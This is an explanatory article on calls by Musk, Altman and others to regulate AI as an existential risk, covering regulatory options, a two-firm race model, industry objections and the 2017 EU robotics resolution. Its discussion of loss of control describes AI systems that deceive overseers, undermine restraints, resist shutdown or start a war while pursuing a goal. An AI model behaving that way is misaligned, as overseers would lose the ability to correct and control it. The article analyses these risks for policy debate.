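# Technology leaders' calls to regulate AI as an existential risk, and the industry's responses, in 2017 and 2023

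## What is being asked for when a technology leader calls for AI regulation?

Since 2014 several heads of technology companies have urged governments to regulate artificial intelligence, arguing that it could destroy humanity. The calls that drew the most attention came in 2017 and 2023. In July 2017 Elon Musk, chief executive of the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, made this argument to a meeting of US state governors, and much of the industry disagreed. In 2023 the heads of the leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, signed a joint warning about extinction, and some of them asked for government licensing. Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Facebook (later Meta), and Yann LeCun, who led the company's AI research, were prominent among those who thought the danger was overstated.

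In these appeals, "regulate" can mean anything from a government study to a ban on building certain systems, so two leaders who both call for regulation may want very different things.

### What the danger is supposed to be

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who gave the concept its standard form, sorted the outcomes into four classes in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012): humanity dies out early; it survives but stagnates permanently; it reaches technological maturity in a dismal form that cannot be repaired; or it reaches maturity in a good form but later ruins itself.

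A war that killed hundreds of millions of people would fall below this threshold if the survivors could rebuild. Bostrom explains why the threshold is so high with a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between the first two is larger, but Parfit thought the difference between the last two was much larger, because killing the remaining 1% would also prevent all later generations from existing.

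Bostrom listed machine intelligence among the possible sources of such a catastrophe, along with advanced biotechnology and molecular nanotechnology. He conceded that no rigorous method yields a precise probability for these scenarios, but argued that a risk can be hard to quantify without being negligible. Much of the later dispute over regulation is about this argument, because supporters of regulation want governments to act on a danger that has no precedent.

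People who call AI an existential risk usually mean either loss of control or catastrophic misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts helped prepare, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes people passively ceding control from AI systems actively undermining the measures that restrain them.

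The active kind usually starts, in these accounts, with training. Developers cannot fully predict what behaviour a model will learn, and it may learn a goal that only happened to coincide with the intended one. In an experiment described in the safety report, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. This is harmless in a game, but it would matter a great deal in a system that could deceive its overseers or resist shutdown and had the access to do damage, such as permission to make payments or run code on large computing networks. The experts judged, on evidence published before December 2025, that existing systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. In August 2026, the Singapore document repeated that existing systems lacked these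 capabilities, but noted that some already use limited abilities of this kind in certain scenarios.

In catastrophic misuse, a person or a state uses AI to do deliberate harm on a vast scale, for instance with a biological weapon. This can happen even when the AI does what its user wants. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. Nobody knows to what extent material obstacles still hold those novices back. Most misuse of AI, such as fraud, is far from an existential risk.

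Misuse and loss of control call for somewhat different rules. To limit misuse, a government can focus on who gets to use a finished model. This is especially difficult with open-weight models, because anyone can download and run their trained parameters and the developer cannot recall them. Loss of control could in principle begin inside the company before a model is released, in which case a rule that takes effect only at release would come too late.

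### From fact-finding to a pause

Proposals differ in whom they bind, when they apply and who enforces them. The table lists common requests from weakest to strongest.

| Request | Whom it binds | When it applies | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government fact-finding | The government itself | Before any rule for companies exists | Nobody, unless lawmakers let the inquiry demand documents |
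| Disclosure | Developers of covered models | At set intervals, at release, or after an accident | A regulator or court, typically through fines for silence or false statements |
| Outside testing | Developers, who must give testers access | Usually before release | A regulator, with or without the power to stop a release |
| Licensing | Anyone who wants to build or release a covered model | Before training or before release | An agency that can refuse or withdraw the permit |
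| Pause | Every developer above some level of capability | At once, for a fixed time or until a condition holds | Governments, or the companies themselves if they merely agree on it |

Disclosure rules don't restrict a company's decisions, so a developer that truthfully reports a dangerous model has complied. Outside testing means the developer is no longer the only judge of its own product. In its closest form, an evaluator works inside the company with nearly the same access as an employee. Licensing is a bigger step than either, because a developer can't build or release a covered model until a government agency grants a permit. A pause halts the training or release of models above some level of capability, no matter how careful the developer is.

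The order is only rough. A testing law that keeps failed models off the market is effectively a licence, and a voluntary pause may restrain companies less than a disclosure rule with heavy fines. Much also depends on which models a rule covers. These proposals mostly target frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. One way to identify these models is a compute threshold, an amount of calculation used in training above which a rule applies. With a high threshold, even strict licensing would affect only a handful of firms, while a low one would also cover universities and start-ups.

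Proposals also differ in whether companies must comply. Companies can disclose information, give testers access or halt work under a law or under a voluntary commitment, which is a public promise that no law obliges them to keep. A company that breaks such a promise risks embarrassment, but it can rewrite the promise first. A law also applies to companies that would never have made such a promise. In the United States, both Congress and the states can pass such laws, though a national law or policy may override state laws, which is called federal preemption.

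AI risk management began with companies' promises and still relies mostly on them. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, documents that set out how they plan to manage risks as their models become more capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes risk management as largely voluntary, with a small number of jurisdictions starting to turn some practices into legal requirements. The report also describes pressure to put speed ahead of caution. That pressure is one reason a company head might sincerely want a law, since a firm that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. A less flattering reason is regulatory capture, the shaping of rules to serve the regulated firms instead of the public.

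Governments face a problem of timing, which the report calls the "evidence dilemma". If policymakers act early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed.

### The calls before July 2017

Musk made his first widely reported request for AI regulation at a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 24 October 2014. Business Insider's *A Comment About Artificial Intelligence Left Elon Musk Frozen On Stage* reports that he was answering an audience member who had asked whether he planned to enter the field of AI. He said that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat" and that he was increasingly inclined to favour "some regulatory oversight, maybe at the national and international level". He also likened AI developers to the man in the stories who summons a demon, sure that he can control it.

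Kedmey (2014) reported Musk's remarks for *Time* in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*. Musk's remark on oversight was much vaguer than that warning. He did not say which agency would be responsible, what duties it would enforce or which companies the rules would cover, so the remark cannot be placed anywhere in the table. His concern about AI predated these remarks. *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*, a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, records that he had joined the centre's advisory board some months earlier and had explained his investment in the AI company Vicarious as a way to keep an eye on the risks.

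Eleven weeks later, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, announced an open letter that asked for much less and had much wider support. Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), announced on 11 January 2015, recommended more research on making AI safe and useful, and stated that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." It did not ask for a law. More than 70 researchers had signed by the day of the announcement, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), and Musk and all three co-founders of DeepMind were among the early signatories. The list later grew into the thousands and came to include LeCun; Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI; and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI.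 These people later disagreed sharply about regulation, but the letter did not require them to take a position on it.

The longer document attached to the letter discusses law, but as a subject for study. In that document, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) asked which policies were worth examining and suggested judging them by whether they could be enforced, would reduce risk and would avoid stifling desirable technology. They mentioned a proposal for a Federal Robotics Commission without endorsing it. They argued that a non-negligible chance of AI coming to surpass people at most mental tasks was enough to justify spending money on the long-term danger, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. Musk responded to the letter's request for research by announcing $10 million for research grants on 15 January,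 as the campaign group Stop Killer Robots noted.

Altman, then president of Y Combinator, a company that funds and trains start-ups, made the first detailed proposal for rules. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, published in the first week of March 2015, he wrote that the US government and all other governments should regulate the development of such intelligence. He added that the US would need a new agency to do this, because the government had lost the trust of the technology industry. He thanked Amodei in particular for reading drafts.

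Altman wanted the rules to cover both deliberate misuse and what he called the "accident" case, in which developers build such a system and it then acts unpredictably. He made five proposals:

1. Governments should watch progress. They would look around the world for groups that were training such a system or already drawing on one, and companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do, without revealing how.
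2. Beyond "a certain checkpoint", developers should work under safeguards. His examples were computers cut off from any network, human approval for each round of self-improvement, and code reviews by third parties.
3. The first superhuman system should have built-in rules: do no harm to humanity, detect rival systems without acting against them, and otherwise leave the world alone.
4. Groups that complied should receive generous research funding, especially for safety work.
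5. Governments should develop a longer-term plan for living alongside such machines.

The demonstrations to regulators are a form of disclosure, and the code reviews are a form of outside testing. Mandatory isolation from networks goes further because it dictates how a developer may work, but Altman did not ask for permits or a halt. He did not say what the checkpoint was, so no company could have known whether the rules applied to it. Altman admitted that the list was "not nearly specific enough" and offered it as the start of a conversation. He also admitted that nobody knew how to implement the third proposal, and he doubted that the safeguards in the second would stop anything beyond accidental errors.

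He also answered the objection that regulation would let another country take the lead. He thought a little regulation was unlikely to cancel US companies' head start and concentration of talent. His argument about enforcement relied largely on the need for funding, since building such a system would probably take a well-funded group, and most investors and large companies do not want to break major laws. He did not see any of this as urgent in the ordinary sense, because he thought superhuman machine intelligence was "probably still decades away".

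Nine months later, on 11 December 2015, OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a non-profit research company with Altman and Musk as co-chairs. Its backers had committed $1 billion, of which it expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years. Its founders asked nothing of governments. They proposed to address the danger by creating a leading laboratory that could put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest and would encourage its researchers to publish. These commitments were voluntary, and the text of the announcement shows how easily such commitments can change. In the copy that Conn (2015) posted on launch day in *OpenAI Announced*, the founders want AI "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's website omits "safely".

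The last major statement before Musk's speech to the governors came from a conference that the Future of Life Institute held at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. The institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the organisers condensed existing proposals into a draft list, surveyed the participants, let small groups rewrite the items, and kept only those that at least 90% of the people present supported. Musk, Hassabis and LeCun all signed the resulting 23 principles.

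Several of the *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) address the most serious dangers. Teams should cooperate "to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards", and planning for catastrophic or existential risks should be in proportion to their expected impact. Systems that rapidly improve or copy themselves "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". That last phrase is as strong as anything in Altman's post, but it doesn't specify who would impose the measures, and no principle calls for a statute or a regulator. Such a call was never likely, because each principle needed 90% support from a room of academics and company researchers.

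Even so, some of those who agreed had reservations. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, endorsed the principle that people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, but told the institute that it bothered him. It seemed to him to imply that superhuman AI was about to arrive, which he considered a distraction from nearer problems such as job losses. He was also much more worried about a terrorist programming an AI system to kill than about a system deciding to do so by itself.

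## What did Elon Musk ask US governors to do in 2017?

On 15 July 2017, six months after the Asilomar conference, Musk told US state governors that government should create an agency to regulate AI. The agency would first learn what developers were doing and then make rules to keep the public safe. He said very little about what the rules should contain and much more about why they were urgent.

Brian Sandoval, the Republican governor of Nevada and incoming chair of the National Governors Association, invited Musk to speak at the closing session of the association's summer meeting in Providence, Rhode Island. The association's *Nevada Governor Brian Sandoval Announces Elon Musk To Appear* advertised a conversation about new technology in energy and transport, not AI regulation, and Musk spent most of the hour on electric cars, solar power and rockets. AI came up because Sandoval asked whether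 robots would take everybody's jobs. Musk replied that they would eventually do everything better than people, but that he was worried about more than jobs.

### Why he thought government could not wait

In the transcript published by The Singju Post, Musk's argument has five steps:

1. Regulation normally follows harm. Bad things happen, the public protests, and many years later the government sets up an agency, over the objections of the companies.
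2. AI could harm civilisation as a whole. Car accidents, plane crashes, faulty drugs and bad food hurt some people, but society carried on.
3. A government that waits for the harm will therefore act too late.
4. No company can slow down alone, because a competitor that keeps going "will crush" it.
5. A regulator must therefore slow down "all the teams in the game".

There are two reasons for the third step. First, nobody can learn from a disaster that ends civilisation. Second, if an agency takes years to set up, a fast-moving technology may develop too quickly to be regulated in time, even after smaller accidents have made the danger clear. The second reason rests on a weaker assumption, since it holds even if civilisation survives the first serious accident.

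Musk offered less support for the second step. He pointed to the speed of recent progress, saying that DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten a champion at the board game Go and that robots had learned to walk within hours. He also said that he had seen the most advanced AI himself, which the governors could not check. In his one detailed scenario, someone tells an AI to maximise the value of a share portfolio. The AI buys defence stocks, bets against consumer stocks and starts a war by hacking an airline's routing system, sending an airliner over a war zone and tipping off the forces below that an enemy aircraft is overhead. Musk modelled this on the Malaysian airliner shot down near the Ukrainian-Russian border, but stressed that he did not believe an AI had been involved.

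The scenario shows how a machine could do great harm while pursuing exactly the goal it was given. It does not show a threat to civilisation, because most wars fall far short of that, and Musk did not explain how this one would escalate or how the system would become impossible to stop.

### Competition as a two-firm game

To explain the fourth step, Musk said a company's shareholders would ask why it was not developing AI faster when its competitor was. A small game, using illustrative numbers that do not come from Musk, makes this reasoning easier to examine.

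Two firms, A and B, each choose to develop AI carefully or fast. If both are careful, each gets a payoff of 3. If one goes fast while the other is careful, the fast firm gets 4 and the careful one gets 0. If both go fast, each gets 1, because neither gains a lead and both run a greater risk of disaster. The table gives A's payoffs, and B's are the same with the roles swapped.

| What B does | A is careful | A goes fast, no regulator | A goes fast, penalty of 2 |
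|---|---|---|---|
| B is careful | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| B goes fast | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Without a regulator, A does better by going fast whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B is careful, and 1 instead of 0 if B is fast. The same is true for B, so both firms go fast and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A mutual promise to be careful does not solve it, because each firm does better by breaking the promise.

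A penalty of 2 for going fast reverses the choice. Against a careful rival, A now gets 2 by going fast and 3 by being careful. Against a fast rival, it gets −1 by going fast and 0 by being careful. Both firms therefore choose to be careful, and neither incurs the penalty. Any penalty above 1 would be enough, since a firm gains only 1 by speeding up.

This only works if the regulator can penalise every firm. If it can penalise A but not B, A will be careful, B will go fast, and A will get 0, which is less than the 1 it would have got in the unregulated race. Martin Ford, who writes about automation, raised the international version of this problem in Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors*. He considered Musk's concerns legitimate but distant, and thought the United States would put itself at too great a disadvantage if it restricted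 its own developers while competing with China. The problem is even greater for a single US state.

The regulator must also be able to tell a fast firm from a careful one. If it catches fast firms only some of the time, a firm will multiply the penalty by the chance of being caught. With a penalty of 2, that chance has to be more than one half before caution is the better choice. *To regulate or not* (2019), a mathematical study of AI races, includes a chance of being caught at each step as a simple form of regulation. Musk's emphasis on government "insight" makes sense because an agency cannot penalise companies for what it does not know they are doing.

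The payoffs are open to dispute. In the game, a race is bad for the firms in it, but in the two-company race in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), both companies earn 2.0 per round if both cut corners and only 1.0 if both are safe. A company that cuts corners also faces a growing risk of a later setback. If that risk is small enough, the companies have no dilemma and a penalty merely slows them down.

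*Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) describes models that vary the speed developers gain by ignoring precautions and the risk of disaster. Under some conditions, developers choose safety without regulation. Under others, the group does better when developers take risks, and penalising all risk-taking suppresses useful innovation. Regulation is needed only where safety would be better for the group but developers do not choose it. Musk's argument implies that AI is such a case, but whether it is depends on how large and how near the danger is.

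Finally, the firms in the simple game choose only once, whereas real companies can watch each other and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which takes up Amodei's call that year to slow AI development so that safety work can catch up, models two profit-seeking firms that can adjust their speed continuously and would both permanently lose their profits in a disaster. When the firms are level with each other, both pause while their systems are only slightly beyond what safety research can handle, but race once the systems are well beyond it. So firms do not always need a regulator to slow down. The result also gives some support to Musk's urgency, since restraint without a government is easiest early on.

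### What Hickenlooper and Ducey got him to specify

Two governors asked Musk what he wanted them to do. One of them, John Hickenlooper, a Democrat from Colorado, asked how leaders should address such a large subject. Musk answered that the "first order of business" was to learn as much as possible about the technology and its progress.

Doug Ducey of Arizona, a Republican who had spent much of his time in office cutting regulations, was less receptive. He was surprised that Musk wanted rules "before we know exactly what we're dealing with". If someone discovered a colourless, odourless, explosive gas, he said, people would demand a ban, and then there would be no natural gas. He still did not understand what regulation Musk had in mind "beyond slow down", which policymakers do not usually impose on entrepreneurs.

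Musk himself had given the governors a similar example earlier in the session. He recalled old state laws that required someone to walk ahead of a car with a lantern, because people feared what a carriage moving by itself might do. He used the story to argue that governments should periodically clear out rules that no longer make sense. But those laws were also precautions against a new machine, and they turned out to be excessive. Musk would presumably reply that cars never threatened civilisation, but then his argument again depends entirely on its second step.

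Musk made his most specific request of the day when he answered Ducey. He proposed "a standard regulatory agency" that would first gain insight into AI activity and, once it understood the situation, make rules to ensure public safety.

Musk's answer to Ducey was milder than what he had said a few minutes earlier. In his remarks on competition, he had said regulators would tell all the companies to "pause and make sure this is safe" and let them go ahead only when convinced. A regulator with that power would in effect be issuing licences. He told Ducey that the agency's first job was fact-finding, which is the weakest kind of request, and he did not ask for any restraint on companies in the meantime.

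Unsurprisingly, people interpreted Musk's request differently. *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’* (Morris, 2017) reported a call for "swift and decisive government intervention", but also quoted Musk as being against overregulation. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, understood it as a request for "strict, preemptive regulations". Musk later chose the milder interpretation. On a Tesla earnings call on 2 August, quoted at length in *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence* (Korosec, 2017), he said that insight "is different from oversight" and should come first. He denied wanting to stop AI development and complained of straw men.

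Even on the stronger reading, Musk's proposal lacked most of what a lawmaker would need. He set no threshold to separate dangerous systems from ordinary software, and he did not say whether the agency could demand documents, inspect laboratories or block a release. He also did not say how a company would convince the agency that a system was safe. Altman had tried to answer some of these questions in a 2015 blog post.

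Musk also never explained why he was asking governors. The American agencies he cited as models were all federal, and governors have no authority over them. Hickenlooper suggested a role for the states a few days later, in an interview in KPBS's *Musk's Warning Sparks Call For Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. He said a bipartisan group of governors could work through possible solutions to hard problems, since states often have to carry out those solutions.

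Hickenlooper said he had thought about the warning more than anything else he heard that weekend, and that one could have "heard a pin drop" while Musk spoke. He also argued for early action on grounds Musk had not raised, saying that everyone in an established industry has something to protect, so a new rule takes away what somebody already has. However, the harms he described, such as AI attacks on a city's electricity and water, were much smaller than the end of civilisation. The National Governors Association's *NGA Summer Meeting Highlights Innovation, International Collaboration* lists the session with Musk but does not mention his request.

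### Would companies leave?

Musk expected companies developing AI, "most of them, not mine", to "squawk" that regulation would stifle innovation and drive the work to China. He didn't believe them. He said that Boeing still built aircraft in the United States despite heavy regulation, and that companies do not move abroad unless the rules are "really overbearing".

Hagemann (2017), in *Have We Reached Peak AI Hysteria?*, published six days after the speech, disagreed, arguing that companies do shift research to countries with looser rules and that cloud computing and cheaper processing make AI research easier to move across borders than most work. He called Musk's solution "uncharacteristically underwhelming". Neither man offered much evidence, but Boeing was a poor example because an aircraft factory is far harder to relocate than a research team. Musk's answer also dealt only with American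 companies that might leave, and not with foreign rivals that had never been under American rules, which are the ones that matter if the regulator must bind every team.

Musk expected most AI companies to object to a regulator. This is puzzling if they are caught in the kind of trap that the two-firm game describes, because a regulator would make all of them better off and they should be asking for one. They might have doubted the danger, expected to win the race, or feared that a real agency would be clumsier than the simple penalty in the game. Any of these would be a reason to question whether the companies saw their situation as Musk did.

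### The comparison with aviation

Musk's companies were already regulated, Tesla by the Department of Transportation and the Environmental Protection Agency, and SpaceX by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). He called being regulated "pretty irksome", but he thought that even committed libertarians would want someone to oversee aircraft makers, in case a company cut corners because profits were down that quarter.

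These agencies do much more than gather information. The FAA certifies aircraft and licenses commercial rocket launches, so SpaceX needed a government license for its main business. An AI agency built on this model would have had the power to keep a system off the market.

The FAA's official history supports Musk's claim that regulation follows harm. A 1931 crash that killed the football coach Knute Rockne led the public to demand more federal oversight, and a 1935 crash killed a US senator. Congress passed a new aviation safety law in 1938. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board, and within about two years Congress created the agency that became the FAA.

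The same history contradicts his claim that companies resist regulation. Congress passed the first major law, the Air Commerce Act of 1926, at the urging of aviation leaders, who believed aeroplanes could not reach their commercial potential without federal safety standards. Fatal accidents were routine, so the industry had a commercial reason to want regulation. AI companies in 2017 had no comparable record of disasters to frighten their customers.

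A regulator with strong powers also does not necessarily remove competitive pressure. Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017, the year of Musk's speech, and two of the planes later crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) describes intense pressure on Boeing to compete with a new Airbus model, which led to cost-cutting and efforts to keep production on schedule. Boeing withheld important test data from the FAA, and FAA managers overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's urging. In the two-firm game, the regulator can see which firm is going fast, but the FAA depended on Boeing for much of what it knew. An AI agency that started with no knowledge of its own would face the same danger.

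The aviation analogy has a more serious limit, given Musk's own argument. Aviation rules improved because investigators could study one crash and prevent the next, but Musk wanted an AI regulator because he thought society might not get a second chance. Aviation therefore gives a reason to have an agency but offers little guidance on how to write good rules before an accident.

### What Musk had to gain

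On the same day that he called for a new regulator, Musk also asked some governors to lift bans on direct car sales, the Associated Press reported. Many states required car makers to sell through franchised dealers, and Tesla wanted to sell directly to customers. Musk met privately with John Bel Edwards of Louisiana, who had recently signed a law that Tesla said blocked its sales there. Edwards suggested that Musk negotiate a compromise with the state's car dealers. Direct sales also came up in private meetings with the governors of Rhode Island and Connecticut, but Musk did not raise them on stage.

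His host had also done business with him. Nevada had granted Tesla a $1.3 billion incentive package for its battery factory in 2014, as Rindels noted in *At governors' conference, Elon Musk talks of autonomous car future*. Musk also had several interests in AI. Futurism's *AI Researchers Disagree With Elon Musk’s Warnings About Artificial Intelligence* lists OpenAI, Tesla's self-driving work and Neuralink, his company for connecting brains to computers.

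None of this shows that Musk was insincere about AI. The dealership laws were a separate issue, on which governors had unusually direct power over his business. An AI agency might well have regulated Tesla's self-driving software, to his disadvantage.

Some critics suspected that Musk had a commercial motive. KQED's *Elon Musk Warns Governors* recalls Maureen Dowd's *Vanity Fair* article from earlier that year, in which critics said that Musk was "buffing his brand" and that his AI warnings were part of a sales strategy. An essay from *The Atlantic*, republished as Nextgov's *Why Zuckerberg and Musk Are Fighting About the Robot Future* (2017), argued that Musk's rocket, car and tunnel companies were worth more if the public saw him as the engineer who would save humanity. The essay applied the same reasoning to Zuckerberg, who had called Musk's warnings "pretty irresponsible" and whose business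 depended on people finding computers friendly.

Because this argument can so easily be used to dismiss both sides, it does little to show which of them was right. Musk had also been giving the same warning since 2014, before OpenAI existed. Still, his request was so vague that his sincerity is hard to test. He gave up nothing by supporting an agency with no stated powers, and nobody could work out what it would have required of Tesla or OpenAI.

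## Why did others in the industry say in 2017 that it was too early?

Most of the technologists who answered Musk in 2017 opposed a new AI regulator, but for different reasons. Some thought the danger was imaginary. Others thought that there was nothing yet for a rule to apply to, that governments should regulate particular uses of AI and leave research alone, or that rules would sacrifice benefits and let other countries take the lead. "Too early" implies that a right time will come, but some of these arguments did not depend on timing. This difference can be hard to see because critics often used several of the arguments at once.

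Each argument has to be tested against Musk's own claim, which was that waiting is itself the risk.

### The danger is not real

On Sunday 23 July 2017, eight days after Musk's speech, Mark Zuckerberg answered viewers' questions in a live Facebook broadcast. One viewer mentioned an interview in which Musk had called AI his largest fear for the future, and asked for Zuckerberg's view (The Next Web, 2017). Zuckerberg said he was optimistic. He did not understand "naysayers" who "try to drum up these doomsday scenarios", and he thought it was "pretty irresponsible". He added, more mildly, that technology can serve good and bad ends, so people need to be careful about what they build and how it will be used (The Next Web, 2017; Lui, 2017).

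Musk replied on Twitter early on Tuesday that he had talked to Zuckerberg about this and that Zuckerberg's "understanding of the subject is limited". AFP covered the quarrel in *Musk, Zuckerberg duel over artificial intelligence* (2017). That evening Zuckerberg posted about the promise of AI in healthcare and self-driving cars, and mentioned a Facebook paper that had just won an award at a computer vision conference. Vanian (2017), in *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk’s View of Artificial Intelligence… Again*, took this as a hint that Zuckerberg's understanding was not so limited.

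The famous exchange contained little argument. Neither man discussed whether people could lose control of an AI system. Zuckerberg's charge of irresponsibility was fair only if the warning was false, which was the point in dispute. He also did not say who should check that developers were careful.

Researchers gave better reasons. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had co-founded iRobot and led MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, told TechCrunch in July that the people who call AI an existential threat "don't work in AI themselves", while those who do know how hard it is to turn anything into a working product (quoted in AIwire, 2017). *Rodney Brooks talking good sense about robots again* (2017) includes another part of the interview, in which Brooks says outsiders saw DeepMind's AlphaGo beat champions at Go and wrongly concluded that such a smart machine could do just about anything.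 Brilliance at one hard task is some evidence of general ability in a person, but not in a program built for that task. Musk had used AlphaGo in this way when he told the governors how fast AI was moving.

Others agreed that the technology was nowhere near dangerous:

- Ryan Calo, a specialist in robotics law at the University of Washington, wrote that nothing in the literature suggested AI could fully model even "the intelligence of a lower mammal", as The Irish Times' *Sorry Elon Musk, machines will not win* (2017) reported.
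- John Giannandrea, the head of search and AI at Google, complained of "unwarranted hype" and called the leap to superhuman intelligence unwarranted too. His remarks, first reported by Bloomberg, appear in Slashdot's *Google's AI Boss Blasts Musk's Scare Tactics on Machine Takeover*.
- Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, told Discover that he had surveyed 300 leading AI researchers, and that most of them expected machines as smart as humans to take at least another 50 years.

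Brooks and Calo both appealed to credentials, which was the weakest part of their case. Demis Hassabis, whose laboratory built AlphaGo, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, both took the long-term danger seriously. The critics' points about the technology itself were much stronger, since AlphaGo could do nothing but play Go.

That still does not rebut Musk's argument, because a government that wants a regulator in time has to consider that dangerous systems might arrive earlier than the most likely date. Suppose, for illustration, that a competent agency takes ten years to build and that there is a 10% chance of dangerous systems arriving within those ten years. A government that waits for clear signs before starting then has a 10% chance of lacking a working regulator when it needs one. Walsh's survey result is compatible with those numbers, because it shows what the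 majority expected, and the risk of waiting comes from the possibility that the minority is right.

Walsh was also calm because he expected safety researchers to have worked out "precisely what safeguards are needed" by the time superintelligence arrived. That may have been too optimistic, and it leaves out Musk's point about competition, since a company under pressure from rivals might not use an available safeguard.

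This argument depended more than any other on the state of AI in 2017. It weakens as AI systems become more general, so anyone who relied on it in 2017 should have been ready to drop it later.

Yann LeCun of Facebook argued that intelligence and the desire to dominate are separate, a point that does not depend on how advanced AI is. In his view, humans seek power over each other because they evolved as social animals, and this drive helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. Machines did not evolve this way, so however intelligent they become, they will not want to take over unless somebody builds that desire into them. Fei-Fei Li, who then directed Stanford's AI laboratory, similarly told Discover that "machine values are human values".

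LeCun's argument, if correct, holds for every level of intelligence, but it rules out only one danger, a desire to dominate people. The share-trading program in Musk's scenario starts a war without any such desire. A system may also resist being switched off, or gather money and computing power, because doing so helps with whatever task it has. So LeCun's argument works only if developers can also give a very capable system the right goals. Whether they can is an engineering problem, and we can learn little about it from the origin of human ambition.

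### There is nothing yet to regulate

Brian Krzanich, chief executive of the chip maker Intel, said at the Web Summit technology conference in Lisbon in November 2017 that it "would be too early to do any kind of regulation today" (quoted in Verdict AI's *From the Influencers*). He thought AI was at its beginning and needed room to grow, and he asked, "What would you regulate around artificial intelligence today?" The physicist Stephen Hawking had warned the same conference on 6 November that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation, and had urged the European Union and other authorities to work on legislation (UPI, 2017).

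Brooks had already put Krzanich's question more sharply. When the TechCrunch interviewer objected that Musk was worried about what AI was going to become, Brooks replied that there is no reason to make a rule now unless it changes something in the world. "Tell me, what behavior do you want to change, Elon?" he asked. He suggested that regulators could start with the self-driving system on Musk's Teslas. He had made the same suggestion to an audience at MIT two days after Musk's speech, according to Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation*.

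It was a fair question, and Musk never answered it properly. But Brooks overlooked some rules that make sense before the danger exists. A duty to report would change what companies tell the government without changing what they build. A rule can also bind nobody until a developer's system passes some threshold, which is roughly what Altman meant by a "certain checkpoint" in 2015. Such a rule would burden companies very little if the dangerous systems never arrived.

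Lawmakers writing a dormant rule have to choose in advance the threshold that triggers it. If they do not know what the dangerous systems will look like, they may choose the wrong one, as had just happened in Europe.

### What the European Parliament asked for

When Krzanich asked what anyone would regulate, the European Parliament had already produced a long list. On 16 February 2017, five months before Musk spoke to the governors, it adopted a resolution on robots and AI, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). Parliament's summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives the vote as 451 to 138 with 20 abstentions, while the German broadcaster DW reported 396 to 123. The resolution was a request for legislation, not a law. Parliament addressed it to the European Commission, the EU's executive, which normally has to propose EU legislation.

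The resolution is mostly about who pays when a robot causes damage. Under the EU's product liability rules, an injured person had to prove the damage, a defect in the product and a causal link between them. Parliament worried that these rules would fail for robots that learn from their own experience. Such a robot might hurt someone even though it had no defect when it left the factory and nobody could have foreseen what it would do.

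Parliament wanted the Commission to choose between two ways of assigning responsibility. Under strict liability, the victim would need to prove only that damage had occurred and that the robot's harmful functioning caused it. Under the "risk management" approach, whoever could minimise the risk would be responsible. Either could be combined with compulsory insurance, like that for cars, and a fund for victims whom no insurance covered. Manufacturers, programmers, owners or users who paid into a fund might have their liability limited in return.

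Parliament also wanted an EU-wide register of advanced robots in categories where one was necessary, and asked the Commission to consider creating an agency for robotics and AI. It suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day have the legal status of "electronic persons". The stated purpose of that status was again to settle who must compensate for damage.

*Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux, 2016), an earlier draft of the text by the member of Parliament in charge of the file, said AI might surpass human intellect "within the space of a few decades". If humanity did not prepare, this could threaten its ability to control its own creation and perhaps "to ensure the survival of the species". The final version drops the warning about survival and keeps only the possibility that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity "in the long-term".

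The resolution offered little to anyone worried about loss of control. Parliament considered it essential that humans have control over intelligent machines at all times, but did not say how, and called for research into long-term risks. An attached model "licence" for designers, which was a list of good practices rather than a government permit, recommended kill switches.

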